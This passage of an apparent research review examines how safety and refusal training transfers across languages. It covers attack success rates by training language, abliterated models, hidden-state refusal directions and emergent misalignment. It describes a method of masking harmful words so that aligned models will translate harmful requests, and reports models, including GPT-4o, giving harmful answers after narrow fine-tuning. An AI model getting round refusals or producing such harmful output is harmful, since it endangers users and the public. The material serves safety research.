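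Krasnodębska and colleagues also tuned the 8B model on each language separately and tested every version in all 12, producing a 12-by-12 matrix of ASRs. The table shows part of the matrix, with the training language in the first column and the test languages across the top. The last column is the average across all 12 test languages, calculated from the published rates.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Czech | Lithuanian | Latvian | Average of 12 |
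|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 6.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 8.3 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 11.5 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 19.6 | 8.1 |
| Czech | 10.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 8.3 |
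| Lithuanian | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.9 | 20.3 | 15.1 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 22.1 | 33.0 | 23.9 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

Measured by ASR, English was the best single training language overall. In 7 of the other 11 languages, training on English pairs led to a lower ASR than training on pairs in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the ASR was 6.2% after training on English and 8.1% after training on Latvian.

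Krasnodębska and colleagues cite related languages as evidence that similarity helps. Spanish and Portuguese transferred well to each other (ASR of 1.9% and 2.1%), as did Polish and Czech (5.6% and 3.9%), but English pairs worked even better in all four. The two Baltic languages provide weaker evidence. Lithuanian pairs reduced the Latvian ASR to 13.8%, which was better than most other languages managed but twice the rate after English training. Latvian pairs left the Lithuanian ASR at 18.0%, the second-worst result among the 11 foreign training languages.

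Transfer was also strongly asymmetric. The ASR in Latvian was 6.2% after tuning on English pairs, but the ASR in English was 35.0% after tuning on Latvian pairs. Typological distance is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference. Faulty training data is a possible cause. A reviewer who read machine translations of 100 pairs per language found that only 63 of the rejected Latvian answers were dangerous, compared with 93 in English. But the French count was also 63, and French was the second-best training language. The model's proficiency in the training language seems a likelier cause.

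The matrix also shows that answering in the wrong language doesn't guarantee a refusal. After training on French, the model answered only 3.4% of Slovenian requests in Slovenian, and its ASR on those requests was 1.4%. After training on Lithuanian, it answered 7.5% of them in Slovenian, but its ASR was 16.4%.

### Limits of RefusEU, and a conflicting result in Italian

All 12 languages in RefusEU are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results can't show whether English-only training would work as well in Finnish, Turkish or Basque.

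In the 70B model, the advantage of balanced training over English-only training may also come partly from using 12 times as many pairs. A fairer comparison would divide the same 2,889 pairs among the 12 languages. The single-language runs used only the 8B model, so they don't show how much the amount of data contributed to the 70B result.

The starting models are another complication, because the English pairs may have restored multilingual refusals that abliteration had only disabled. But restoration can't explain all the 8B results. After English-only tuning, the abliterated 8B model had an ASR of 2.1% in Slovenian and 6.2% in Latvian, well below the 33.7% and 34.6% of Meta's ordinary 8B instruct model. (The link for the 8B starting model leads to a community model, NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, which may differ from Meta's in ways other than abliteration.) In the 70B model, by contrast,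 English-only tuning left the Slovenian ASR at 19.8%, above the ordinary instruct model's 7.4%.

*AI Safety Lost in Translation* (Wu and Brandao, 2026) reports less encouraging results than RefusEU. The study tested small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families in English and Italian, and most were less safe in Italian. It used supervised fine-tuning on good answers instead of DPO. Training on English alone sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not solve the problem, since bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Changing the prompt was generally effective.

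Italian is a high-resource language with the same alphabet and basic word order as English, so typological distance is an unlikely cause of these failures. In RefusEU, English-only DPO lowered the 8B model's ASR in Italian from 64.3% to 2.9%. The method may explain the difference, because DPO teaches a model to avoid harmful answers as well as prefer safe ones. The models and data also differ, so this is only a guess.

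### How far added languages reach

RefusEU includes an intermediate step between English-only and balanced training. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 70B model on 17,334 pairs in six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese). This lowered the ASR from 19.8% with English-only training to 11.1% in Slovenian, and from 13.5% to 5.8% in Slovak, but made little difference in Latvian (7.5% and 6.7%). Training on a few large languages therefore lowered the ASR in some smaller ones, but including the smaller languages themselves lowered it much more. Here, too, each step added pairs as well as languages.

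The October 2026 study by Neuwinger and colleagues is the best test of languages outside the tuning data, although it used 44 languages rather than a few. The main difficulty was producing the data, because well-aligned models often refuse even to translate a harmful request. The researchers solved this by removing the harmful words first. For example, a request for instructions on making a drug becomes a template with a placeholder marked "illicit substance". The template is harmless on its own, so a model will translate it.

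Another step fills the placeholder in the target language. Inserting a harmful substance produces a request the model should refuse, while inserting a harmless one, such as soap, produces a similar request it should answer. A third version uses names from the local culture, such as a local extremist group. Other models check the results. This process turned 2,000 English requests into training data in 44 languages. The 60-language test set came from separate requests and includes 16 languages held out of the training data, among them Basque, Georgian, Hausa and Zulu.

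Neuwinger and colleagues first fine-tuned instruct models on refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, and then used DPO. Most of the safety improvement came from the first step. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 15.9% to 1.7% but raised over-refusal from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO then reduced over-refusal to 5.3%, with an ASR of 2.0%. In the DPO data they describe for Apertus, the Swiss model, 91% of the 58,272 pairs likewise taught the model to answer harmless requests, because the fine-tuned model already complied with so few harmful ones.

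The combined training worked almost as well in the held-out languages as in the others. The table gives the average ASR on translated requests, excluding English.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

For Llama, the ASR fell by 88% in relative terms in the trained languages and by 87% in the held-out ones. For Apertus and Olmo, the relative reduction was about 10 percentage points smaller in the held-out languages. The ASR in held-out languages also fell for requests with local names, from 10.5% to 1.3% for Llama and from 13.7% to 0.1% for Apertus.

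### Results by language, and over-refusal

Some of the averaged results differ greatly between languages. The next table gives the ASR and over-refusal rate, in percent, before and after the full training.

| Language | In tuning data | Llama ASR | Llama over-refusal | Apertus ASR | Apertus over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 9.9 → 0.2 | 6.4 → 5.8 | 5.5 → 0.9 | 20.8 → 6.2 |
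| Finnish | yes | 16.9 → 4.1 | 5.8 → 8.4 | 14.1 → 1.7 | 9.1 → 10.3 |
| Turkish | yes | 29.2 → 2.1 | 1.1 → 9.5 | 8.9 → 0.9 | 7.6 → 7.0 |
| Korean | yes | 30.7 → 2.1 | 1.0 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 1.1 | 5.4 → 10.3 |
| Swahili | yes | 16.8 → 2.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 13.9 → 1.4 | 7.1 → 10.5 |
| Yoruba | yes | 20.4 → 2.4 | 0.0 → 14.7 | 26.7 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 27.3 |
| Basque | no | 29.2 → 1.5 | 0.8 → 10.7 | 13.7 → 1.7 | 3.4 → 12.3 |
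| Georgian | no | 21.3 → 2.2 | 3.1 → 0.0 | 13.7 → 1.3 | 5.6 → 5.3 |
| Maltese | no | 8.4 → 1.5 | 3.0 → 4.0 | 10.1 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 3.7 |
| Hausa | no | 8.7 → 3.6 | 10.4 → 7.7 | 11.1 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 0.0 |
| Zulu | no | 26.9 → 6.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 12.4 → 9.7 | 3.3 → 0.0 |

Basque and Georgian are the most informative held-out languages because neither has a relative in the tuning data. The attack success rate fell by at least 87% in both languages and both models, so refusal can transfer without a related language in the tuning data.

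Hausa and Zulu account for most of the remaining gap in Apertus. Without them, its average ASR in the held-out languages would be 1.4% instead of 2.3%, close to the 1.1% in the trained languages. Zulu did relatively poorly even though the tuning data included Swahili, another agglutinative Bantu language. Basque did well despite having no relative in the tuning data.

Llama's over-refusal rose mainly in the held-out languages, which the ASR doesn't show. Averaged by group, the published over-refusal rates hardly changed in the trained languages (4.6% to 4.8%) but rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in the held-out ones. In Basque, the rate rose from 0.8% to 10.7%. Llama thus seems to have learned to refuse in the held-out languages somewhat better than it learned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Apertus, over-refusal fell on average in both groups, though it rose in Basque. Some languages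 had fewer than 30 answers to harmless prompts that the judge could score, so individual rates, especially the zeros, may be unreliable.

Tuning had much larger side effects on Olmo. Its average ASR across all languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9%, but its over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. It refused 32.3% of harmless requests in Turkish and 45.1% in Swahili, compared with about 1% or less before tuning. In Amharic, its ASR rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the tuning data included Amharic. The starting rate may have been low because Olmo's comprehension of Amharic was poor, in which case better comprehension would have made more harmful answers possible.

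The training also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, from 84.0% to 68.5%. Neuwinger and colleagues think the quality of the general instruction data may be the cause.

These results depend partly on the judge model. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models judge a sample of 5,000 answers from Llama and Apertus. Agreement on which answers were harmful was only moderate, but both judges still found a large drop in ASR after the full training.

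The experiment doesn't show how much the 43 languages other than English contributed, because it included no comparable run on the English data alone. Such a run would be the most useful addition to the study, since English pairs alone produced most of the effect in RefusEU.

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested a public model made by training the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on RefusEU, whose data covers only the 12 European languages. On the MultiJail test set, the average ASR in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 4.3% before this training and 0.0% after it. European data may therefore be enough to suppress harmful answers in very different languages. However, there are no over-refusal figures for this model, and it may refuse harmless requests too.

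### Making languages agree inside the model

Translating answers into dozens of languages is expensive. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers in English and translated only the requests. It added a second term to the DPO loss that rewards the model for representing the same request similarly in every language.

For each request, they take $m$ translations and record the model's internal state at the last token of each. A small trainable layer turns each state into a vector, which they scale to length one. These vectors form the columns of a matrix with $m$ singular values, $s_1$ to $s_m$. The singular values measure how much the vectors spread along $m$ perpendicular directions, starting with the direction they share most. If all the vectors lie on one line, only $s_1$ is above zero. The consistency loss therefore rewards a large $s_1$ relative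 to the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j/\tau}} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

Training averages $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$ over the requests in a batch. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly differences between the singular values count, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term.

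With two languages and $\tau = 1$, the calculation is simple. If the English and Swahili vectors for a request are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the loss is 0.69. At an angle of 60 degrees, they are 1.22 and 0.71, and the loss is 0.47. If the vectors are identical, the values are 1.41 and 0, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.22. (Vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions would also give 0.22, since they lie on one line, but translations are unlikely to start out that far apart.)

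Bu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary English-only DPO, so their study also tests English-only tuning in languages from outside Europe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Language | Before | English-only DPO | DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Chinese | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Japanese | 92.2 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
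| Arabic | 93.9 | 96.1 | 98.3 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |

English-only DPO removed 92% of the unsafe answers in English but only 1% in Swahili, so leakage was about 0.90, far higher than anywhere in RefusEU. Ancestry again predicts the results poorly, since Japanese, which is unrelated to English, ended at 97.8%, while Pashto and Kurdish, which are Indo-European like English, ended at 30.0% and 17.2%.

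The Swahili figure may exaggerate the danger. Only 6.1% of the model's Swahili answers were "safe" in the test above, but on MultiJail the same model gave harmful answers to just 30.8% of Swahili requests before tuning. The requests differ, but the earlier test may also have counted useless answers as unsafe. This is plausible because the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also produced a lot of nonsense in Hausa.

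Larger models gained less from English-only DPO in the five low-resource languages. The average share of safe answers rose by 22 percentage points in the 1.5B Qwen model, 14 points in the 3B model and 10 points in the 7B model. Bu and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on representations shared between languages and develop more language-specific ones. The 70B Llama model's high ASRs in Slovenian and Slovak fit this pattern, but two model families are weak evidence for a general rule.

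With the consistency loss, more than 90% of answers were safe in each of the ten languages, including Swahili. Training used about 1.8 million tokens, compared with 0.59 million for English-only DPO and about 15 million for MPO, an earlier multilingual method. The 7B model's average on MMMLU-lite, a multilingual knowledge test, fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while the average for Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Applying the loss at a middle layer of the Qwen model instead of the last layer preserved more knowledge but improved safety less.

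The consistency loss trains a model to represent translations of the same request similarly, but it doesn't train the model to distinguish between different requests. A model could therefore represent harmful and harmless Swahili requests alike, refuse both, and still score well on safety. Testing the model on harmless Swahili requests would show whether it had learned to recognise harm in Swahili.

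MultiJail also covers five languages that were not used in the consistency training: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. Their average ASR in the 7B model was 8.1% before tuning, 3.6% after English-only DPO and 0.5% with the consistency loss. English-only DPO removed 55% of the harmful answers in these languages, slightly less than the 61% it removed in English. In Korean it removed 44%, but this was a drop from 18 harmful answers to 10 across 315 requests, and these counts are too small to show that Korean benefited less than English.

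## What carries over inside the model

In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, English-only tuning removed most of Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers in English but almost none in Swahili. To refuse a Swahili request for a phishing email, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, turn that recognition into a decision to refuse, and put the refusal into words. Failures at different steps can produce the same answer, so researchers look for the failing step in the model's internal states.

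### Recognition, decision and wording

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies one internal direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, which suggests that models recognise harm separately from deciding whether to refuse. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing its judgment of the request. A model could therefore recognise harm in Swahili and still comply, or refuse a request that it represents as harmless. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together.

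Wording probably matters least for safety, because a model that can't phrase a refusal in Slovenian can still refuse in English, as Krasnodębska and colleagues' 8B Llama model may often have done. But a refusal too garbled for a judge to recognise will count as a failure.

### How researchers read a hidden state

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Researchers record this state at the end of many harmful and harmless requests. They can then train a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A simpler method takes the difference between the average harmful and harmless states, as in abliteration:

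$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert} \qquad\qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Here $\mu$ is an average hidden state, $v$ is a unit vector, and $h(x)$ is the hidden state for request $x$. The score $s(x)$ measures how far $h(x)$ lies along $v$.

Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 3.5 for harmfulness, and that English requests average 6 if harmful and 1 if harmless (invented numbers). If Swahili requests average 3 and −1, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but it complies with the typical harmful request because the score is below the refusal threshold.

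A classifier's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the hidden state and observe how the answers change. Refusal is said to "lie along one direction" if moving the hidden state along a single line is enough to make the model refuse much more or much less often.

### A direction that languages share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the refusal direction is the same across languages. (This is not the Wang group behind XSafety.) They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages, including Polish, Thai and Yoruba. A direction computed from English alone controlled refusal in the other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had similar effects, and the directions were nearly parallel.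 When the researchers strengthened the English direction in Google's Gemma-2-9B, compliance with harmful requests fell to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The words "safety-aligned" in the title limit the finding to languages in which the model already refuses reliably. Yoruba was not one of them, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 3.5% in German. The finding is therefore that refusal uses much the same mechanism in the languages where it works, which doesn't guarantee that English tuning will make it work in others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found uneven sharing in languages such as Bashkir, which is consistent with this limit.

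Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to poor recognition of harmful requests, because harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are tighter and further apart. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. But Llama was far less safe in Yoruba than in German despite the higher score, so the score can't explain the difference between them.

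The shared mechanism may be small. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that fewer than 0.3% of neurons jointly regulate safety across languages, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that a sparse set of pathways through the layers carries safety from high-resource languages to others. Li and colleagues likewise found a small group of multilingual toxicity neurons. If English tuning acts mainly on shared components like these, another language should benefit only to the extent that requests in that language activate them.

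### Harm recognised but not acted on

Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested recognition directly in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended Wang and colleagues' dataset to 23 languages and gave three instruct models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. GPT-4o mini classified each answer as a refusal or not. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample, and most of its errors were other answers labelled as refusals.

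The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused, with the percentage of harmless requests it refused in brackets. Resource levels are based on Common Crawl shares.

| Language | Resource level | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 89.5 (0.4) | 97.9 (2.0) | 92.7 (0.4) |
| Japanese | high | 80.8 (0.8) | 89.7 (2.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| Hindi | medium | 66.3 (3.4) | 92.7 (1.4) | 67.0 (1.2) |
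| Sinhala | low | 41.4 (11.6) | 67.0 (5.8) | 40.9 (4.8) |
| Khmer | low | 31.1 (7.0) | 74.3 (5.4) | 44.8 (5.2) |
| Swahili | low | 22.9 (9.0) | 86.2 (1.0) | 38.6 (0.8) |
| Yoruba | low | 43.5 (39.8) | 66.6 (30.4) | 20.8 (9.8) |
| Amharic | low | 4.4 (5.4) | 72.7 (14.4) | 9.8 (7.0) |

On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9% in the low-resource ones. In Amharic and Yoruba, Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate, so its answers give little evidence that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages.

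The model's hidden states can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even in many languages where it rarely refuses. Aziz and colleagues computed one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and scored requests in the other languages along it. In most languages, a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even in the weakest cases the rate was well above the 50% expected by chance. However, harmful requests in low-resource languages tended to score lower, as in the invented Swahili example. Artificially raising the scores restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones.

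This suggests that the decision is the main problem, so the researchers tried to correct it. They trained a small classifier on hidden states from the high-resource languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Depending on the classifier's output, they raised or lowered the harmfulness signal while the model answered. In the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% on average, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

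The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 93.7% were harmful requests that the classifier had missed. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the classifier had flagged but the model still didn't refuse after the signal was raised. Amharic was the extreme case for Qwen, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but the model failed to refuse so many of them that these flagged failures made up more than half of all harmful requests. Some of these could be failures of wording, since a garbled answer wouldn't count as a refusal.

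Translated prompts could make recognition look easier than it is, because they keep the phrasing of the English originals. The researchers therefore also tried five sets of prompts from Indonesia, in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote or edited these prompts, which include local harms. The classifier missed only about 5% of the harmful ones, and the repair raised Qwen's refusal rate from 6.0% to 68.1%.

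### No stable pattern by family or script

Aziz and colleagues also calibrated the classifier with examples from one low-resource language and tested it on another. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Gemma's classifier averaged 0.912 when calibrated and tested on the same language and 0.908 when the languages differed. Llama's averaged 0.804 and 0.628.

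The researchers found no stable pattern by language family or script. Transfer between Swahili and Yoruba, both Niger-Congo languages, varied widely between models. In Gemma, Swahili scored 0.97 to 0.98 with examples from almost any of the other languages, while in Llama, Burmese scored poorly with most of them. The researchers consider six languages too few to draw a conclusion about typology. They also tested how a classifier's calibration transfers, so the result doesn't show that family and script are irrelevant to English-only tuning.

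### The opposing result from four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5 and AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen for African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety dataset, and then rewrote them to fit local culture.

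Their main measure is the share of the English signal that another language retains. They calculate it by dividing the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in that language, measured along the English direction, by the same gap in English. In the invented example, the gap is 4 in Swahili and 5 in English, so Swahili retains 80%. The actual shares were far lower. The table gives them in percent for the literal translations, at layer 16 of each model.

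| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

A negative value means harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Results for the culturally adapted and literal prompts differed by at most 3.2 percentage points, so language and model mattered much more than local phrasing.

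The models represented harmful and harmless prompts differently in these languages, but mostly not along the English direction. The published figures imply that the average difference was 28% to 60% as large as in English. Part of that difference could reflect topic or style rather than harm.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase. It averaged about 1%, so they conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. That seems too strong, because a model can refuse in other words or in another language. Hausa had the highest probability of the four languages (3.6%) despite retaining almost none of the English signal, while Swahili averaged 0.2% across the models. The internal measure was therefore a poor guide to which languages had more refusals, although a breakdown by model might fit better.

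### Whether the two studies disagree

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Like Aziz and colleagues, Oppong and colleagues think the models may represent harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal, citing a case where Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent Swahili. The papers also measure different things. Aziz and colleagues tested whether harmful requests rank above harmless ones, whereas Oppong and colleagues' retained share measures the size of the gap relative to English. If the gap is 5 in English and 0.5 in Hausa, Hausa retains only 10%. But if individual Hausa scores typically vary by 0.2 around their averages, a harmful request will still outrank a harmless one about 96% of the time.

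The negative values are harder to reconcile. If harmful prompts score lower on average, they are unlikely to rank higher most of the time, yet Aziz and colleagues found ranking well above chance for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5. One possible reason is that they computed the direction from ten languages and chose the layer separately for each model, while the other study used only English and compared all models at layer 16. The prompts also differed, and Do-Not-Answer includes subtler risks, such as misinformation and excessive reliance on chatbots. Aziz and colleagues' classifier also did worse on such prompts.

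The action-failure account currently has better support because its evidence includes interventions that changed the models' behaviour. The study of African languages is correlational, and its researchers warn that Amharic's fragmented tokenization may distort the measurements. But the interventions only partly worked, and results varied by model, so some failures of recognition probably remain. Applying both measures to the same prompts, models and layers would show how much of the conflict is real.

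Neither study tuned a model on English pairs. But if the action-failure account is right, English pairs may teach a model to refuse at scores typical of English requests, and many Swahili requests score lower. In that case, a few dozen Swahili examples could help considerably.

### Hidden states before and after alignment

Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, compared models before and after alignment. For each language, they used 2,500 toxic and 2,500 non-toxic sentences and reduced the hidden states to the two dimensions in which they varied most. They calculated how much of the variation came from the difference between toxic and non-toxic sentences. In Llama 2 7B, this share rose from 0.8% to 61.2% in English, a gain of 60.4 percentage points. It rose by 26.9 points in German, 20.0 in Hindi and 10.1 in Chinese.

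Alignment changed the representation of toxicity in all four languages, but less than half as much in the non-English ones. A further analysis with ten dimensions and more models gave similar results for German and Chinese. In Hindi, some models separated the sentences less well after alignment.

These figures are limited evidence about English-only tuning. They compare Meta's base and chat models, which differ in instruction tuning as well as preference tuning, and the tuning data may not have been all English. Toxic sentences aren't requests, so separating them is only loosely related to refusing. All three non-English languages have a fair amount of training text, so the figures don't show what happens in low-resource languages.

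### When English training makes a model worse

Harmful changes can also carry over from one language to another. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the case that made the effect known, in which GPT-4o gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after training on insecure code.

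*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text and tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment appeared in all eight languages, to different degrees. The languages seemed to share an internal direction for misalignment, and the effect was strongest in those whose representations overlapped most with that direction. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern for reductions in toxicity.

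Two studies give reason for caution about the size of such effects. In a related stress test of Tiny Aya, Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* found that many answers were too confused to be clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. An apparently rapid recovery after retraining on good data largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

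Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Gemini to write 1,000 ordinary requests and answers, translated them into eight languages, and fine-tuned six small models on each language separately. They tested every model on 440 adversarial prompts in English and in the language it was tuned on. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that three of the models complied with before and after tuning.

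| Model | Tuning language | Tested in English | Tested in the tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | same test |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | same test |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
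| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | same test |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Training Llama on Hindi made it comply with more harmful prompts in English and fewer in Hindi. Qwen complied with fewer in every case shown, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so the drop may be general deterioration. The larger Gemma-3-4B hardly changed in English after English training, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before.

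Compliance increased more in languages with more text online, but the correlation was statistically significant in only two of the six models, both with about 1 billion parameters. It was not significant in any model when the test was in English. The size of the internal change also predicted behaviour poorly. In five of the six models, English training moved the safety direction furthest, yet the English-tuned models often stayed closest to their original compliance rate.

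These studies don't show that bad changes transfer across languages more easily than good ones. The harmless-tuning experiment didn't test English-tuned models in other languages, so it provides no leakage figure to compare with those for refusal training. Emergent misalignment did spread to Hausa and Yoruba, but English refusal training has also worked well in some languages and poorly in others.

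There is still a plausible reason to expect an asymmetry. To refuse, a model must recognise that a request is harmful, decide to refuse and word the refusal, but it can comply simply because one of the first two steps failed. However, a useful harmful answer requires more skill in the language than a stock refusal does, which should limit the damage in languages where the model is weak. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on matched English data, one towards refusal and the other away from it, and compare the changes in log-odds in every language.

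## Which features of a language predict alignment failures

Leakage varies so much between languages that a way to predict it would be useful, especially for languages with no safety tests of their own. The claim under test is that structural distance from English predicts leakage once one allows for the amount of training text. As a regression over languages $\ell$, it looks like this:

$$\text{leakage}_\ell = a + b\,\log(\text{text}_\ell) + c\,\text{distance}_\ell + \text{error}_\ell$$

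The claim is that $c$ is above zero. If $c$ is zero and only $b$ matters, Basque should lose no more of an English-trained behaviour than a close relative of English that has equally little text.

None of the tuning experiments described so far includes this regression, and most cover too few languages for it. The published regressions use finished models, so English-only tuning may or may not have caused the differences they find between languages.

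*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 50 papers selected from about 1,500. It identifies pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck in transferring safety training, citing the experiments by Shen and colleagues. The review also includes the claim that morphologically rich languages and rare scripts suffer from fragmented tokens and weaker representations, but it cites no test of this and reports no regression of its own. It mentions a study in which prompts that mixed several languages got past refusals at rates that depended on linguistic distance. That study is only indirect evidence that distance matters, because mixing languages within a prompt is a different problem from asking in one unfamiliar language.

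### Resource level

In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) tested five 2024 models in the European Union's 24 official languages. They machine-translated 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests that sound harmful into each language. They fitted a logistic regression with one predictor, the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl.

Harmful answers were significantly more common in languages with less text for GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. The fitted curve for GPT-4o predicts 3.6% harmful answers for a language with English's share of text and 13% for one with Maltese's share. For Mistral Large 2, it predicts 3.7% and 18%. The slopes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were in the same direction, but these models answered only about 1% of the harmful requests, so there was little variation to explain. Gemini also refused nearly 90%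 of the harmless requests. Llama 3.1 405B had a slight slope in the opposite direction. The amount of text in a language did not predict refusals of harmless requests for any model.

The regressions make the results look too certain because each treated 2,400 answers from only 24 languages as independent evidence about resource level. The 100 answers in Maltese, for example, share one value of the predictor and anything else peculiar to Maltese, such as a weakness in the translation system. Kanepajs and colleagues also fitted an ordinary regression to the 24 language averages, which avoids the problem. The p-value for GPT-4o rose from below 0.001 to 0.011, and for Mistral it rose to 0.001, so both results are still significant, but less strongly.

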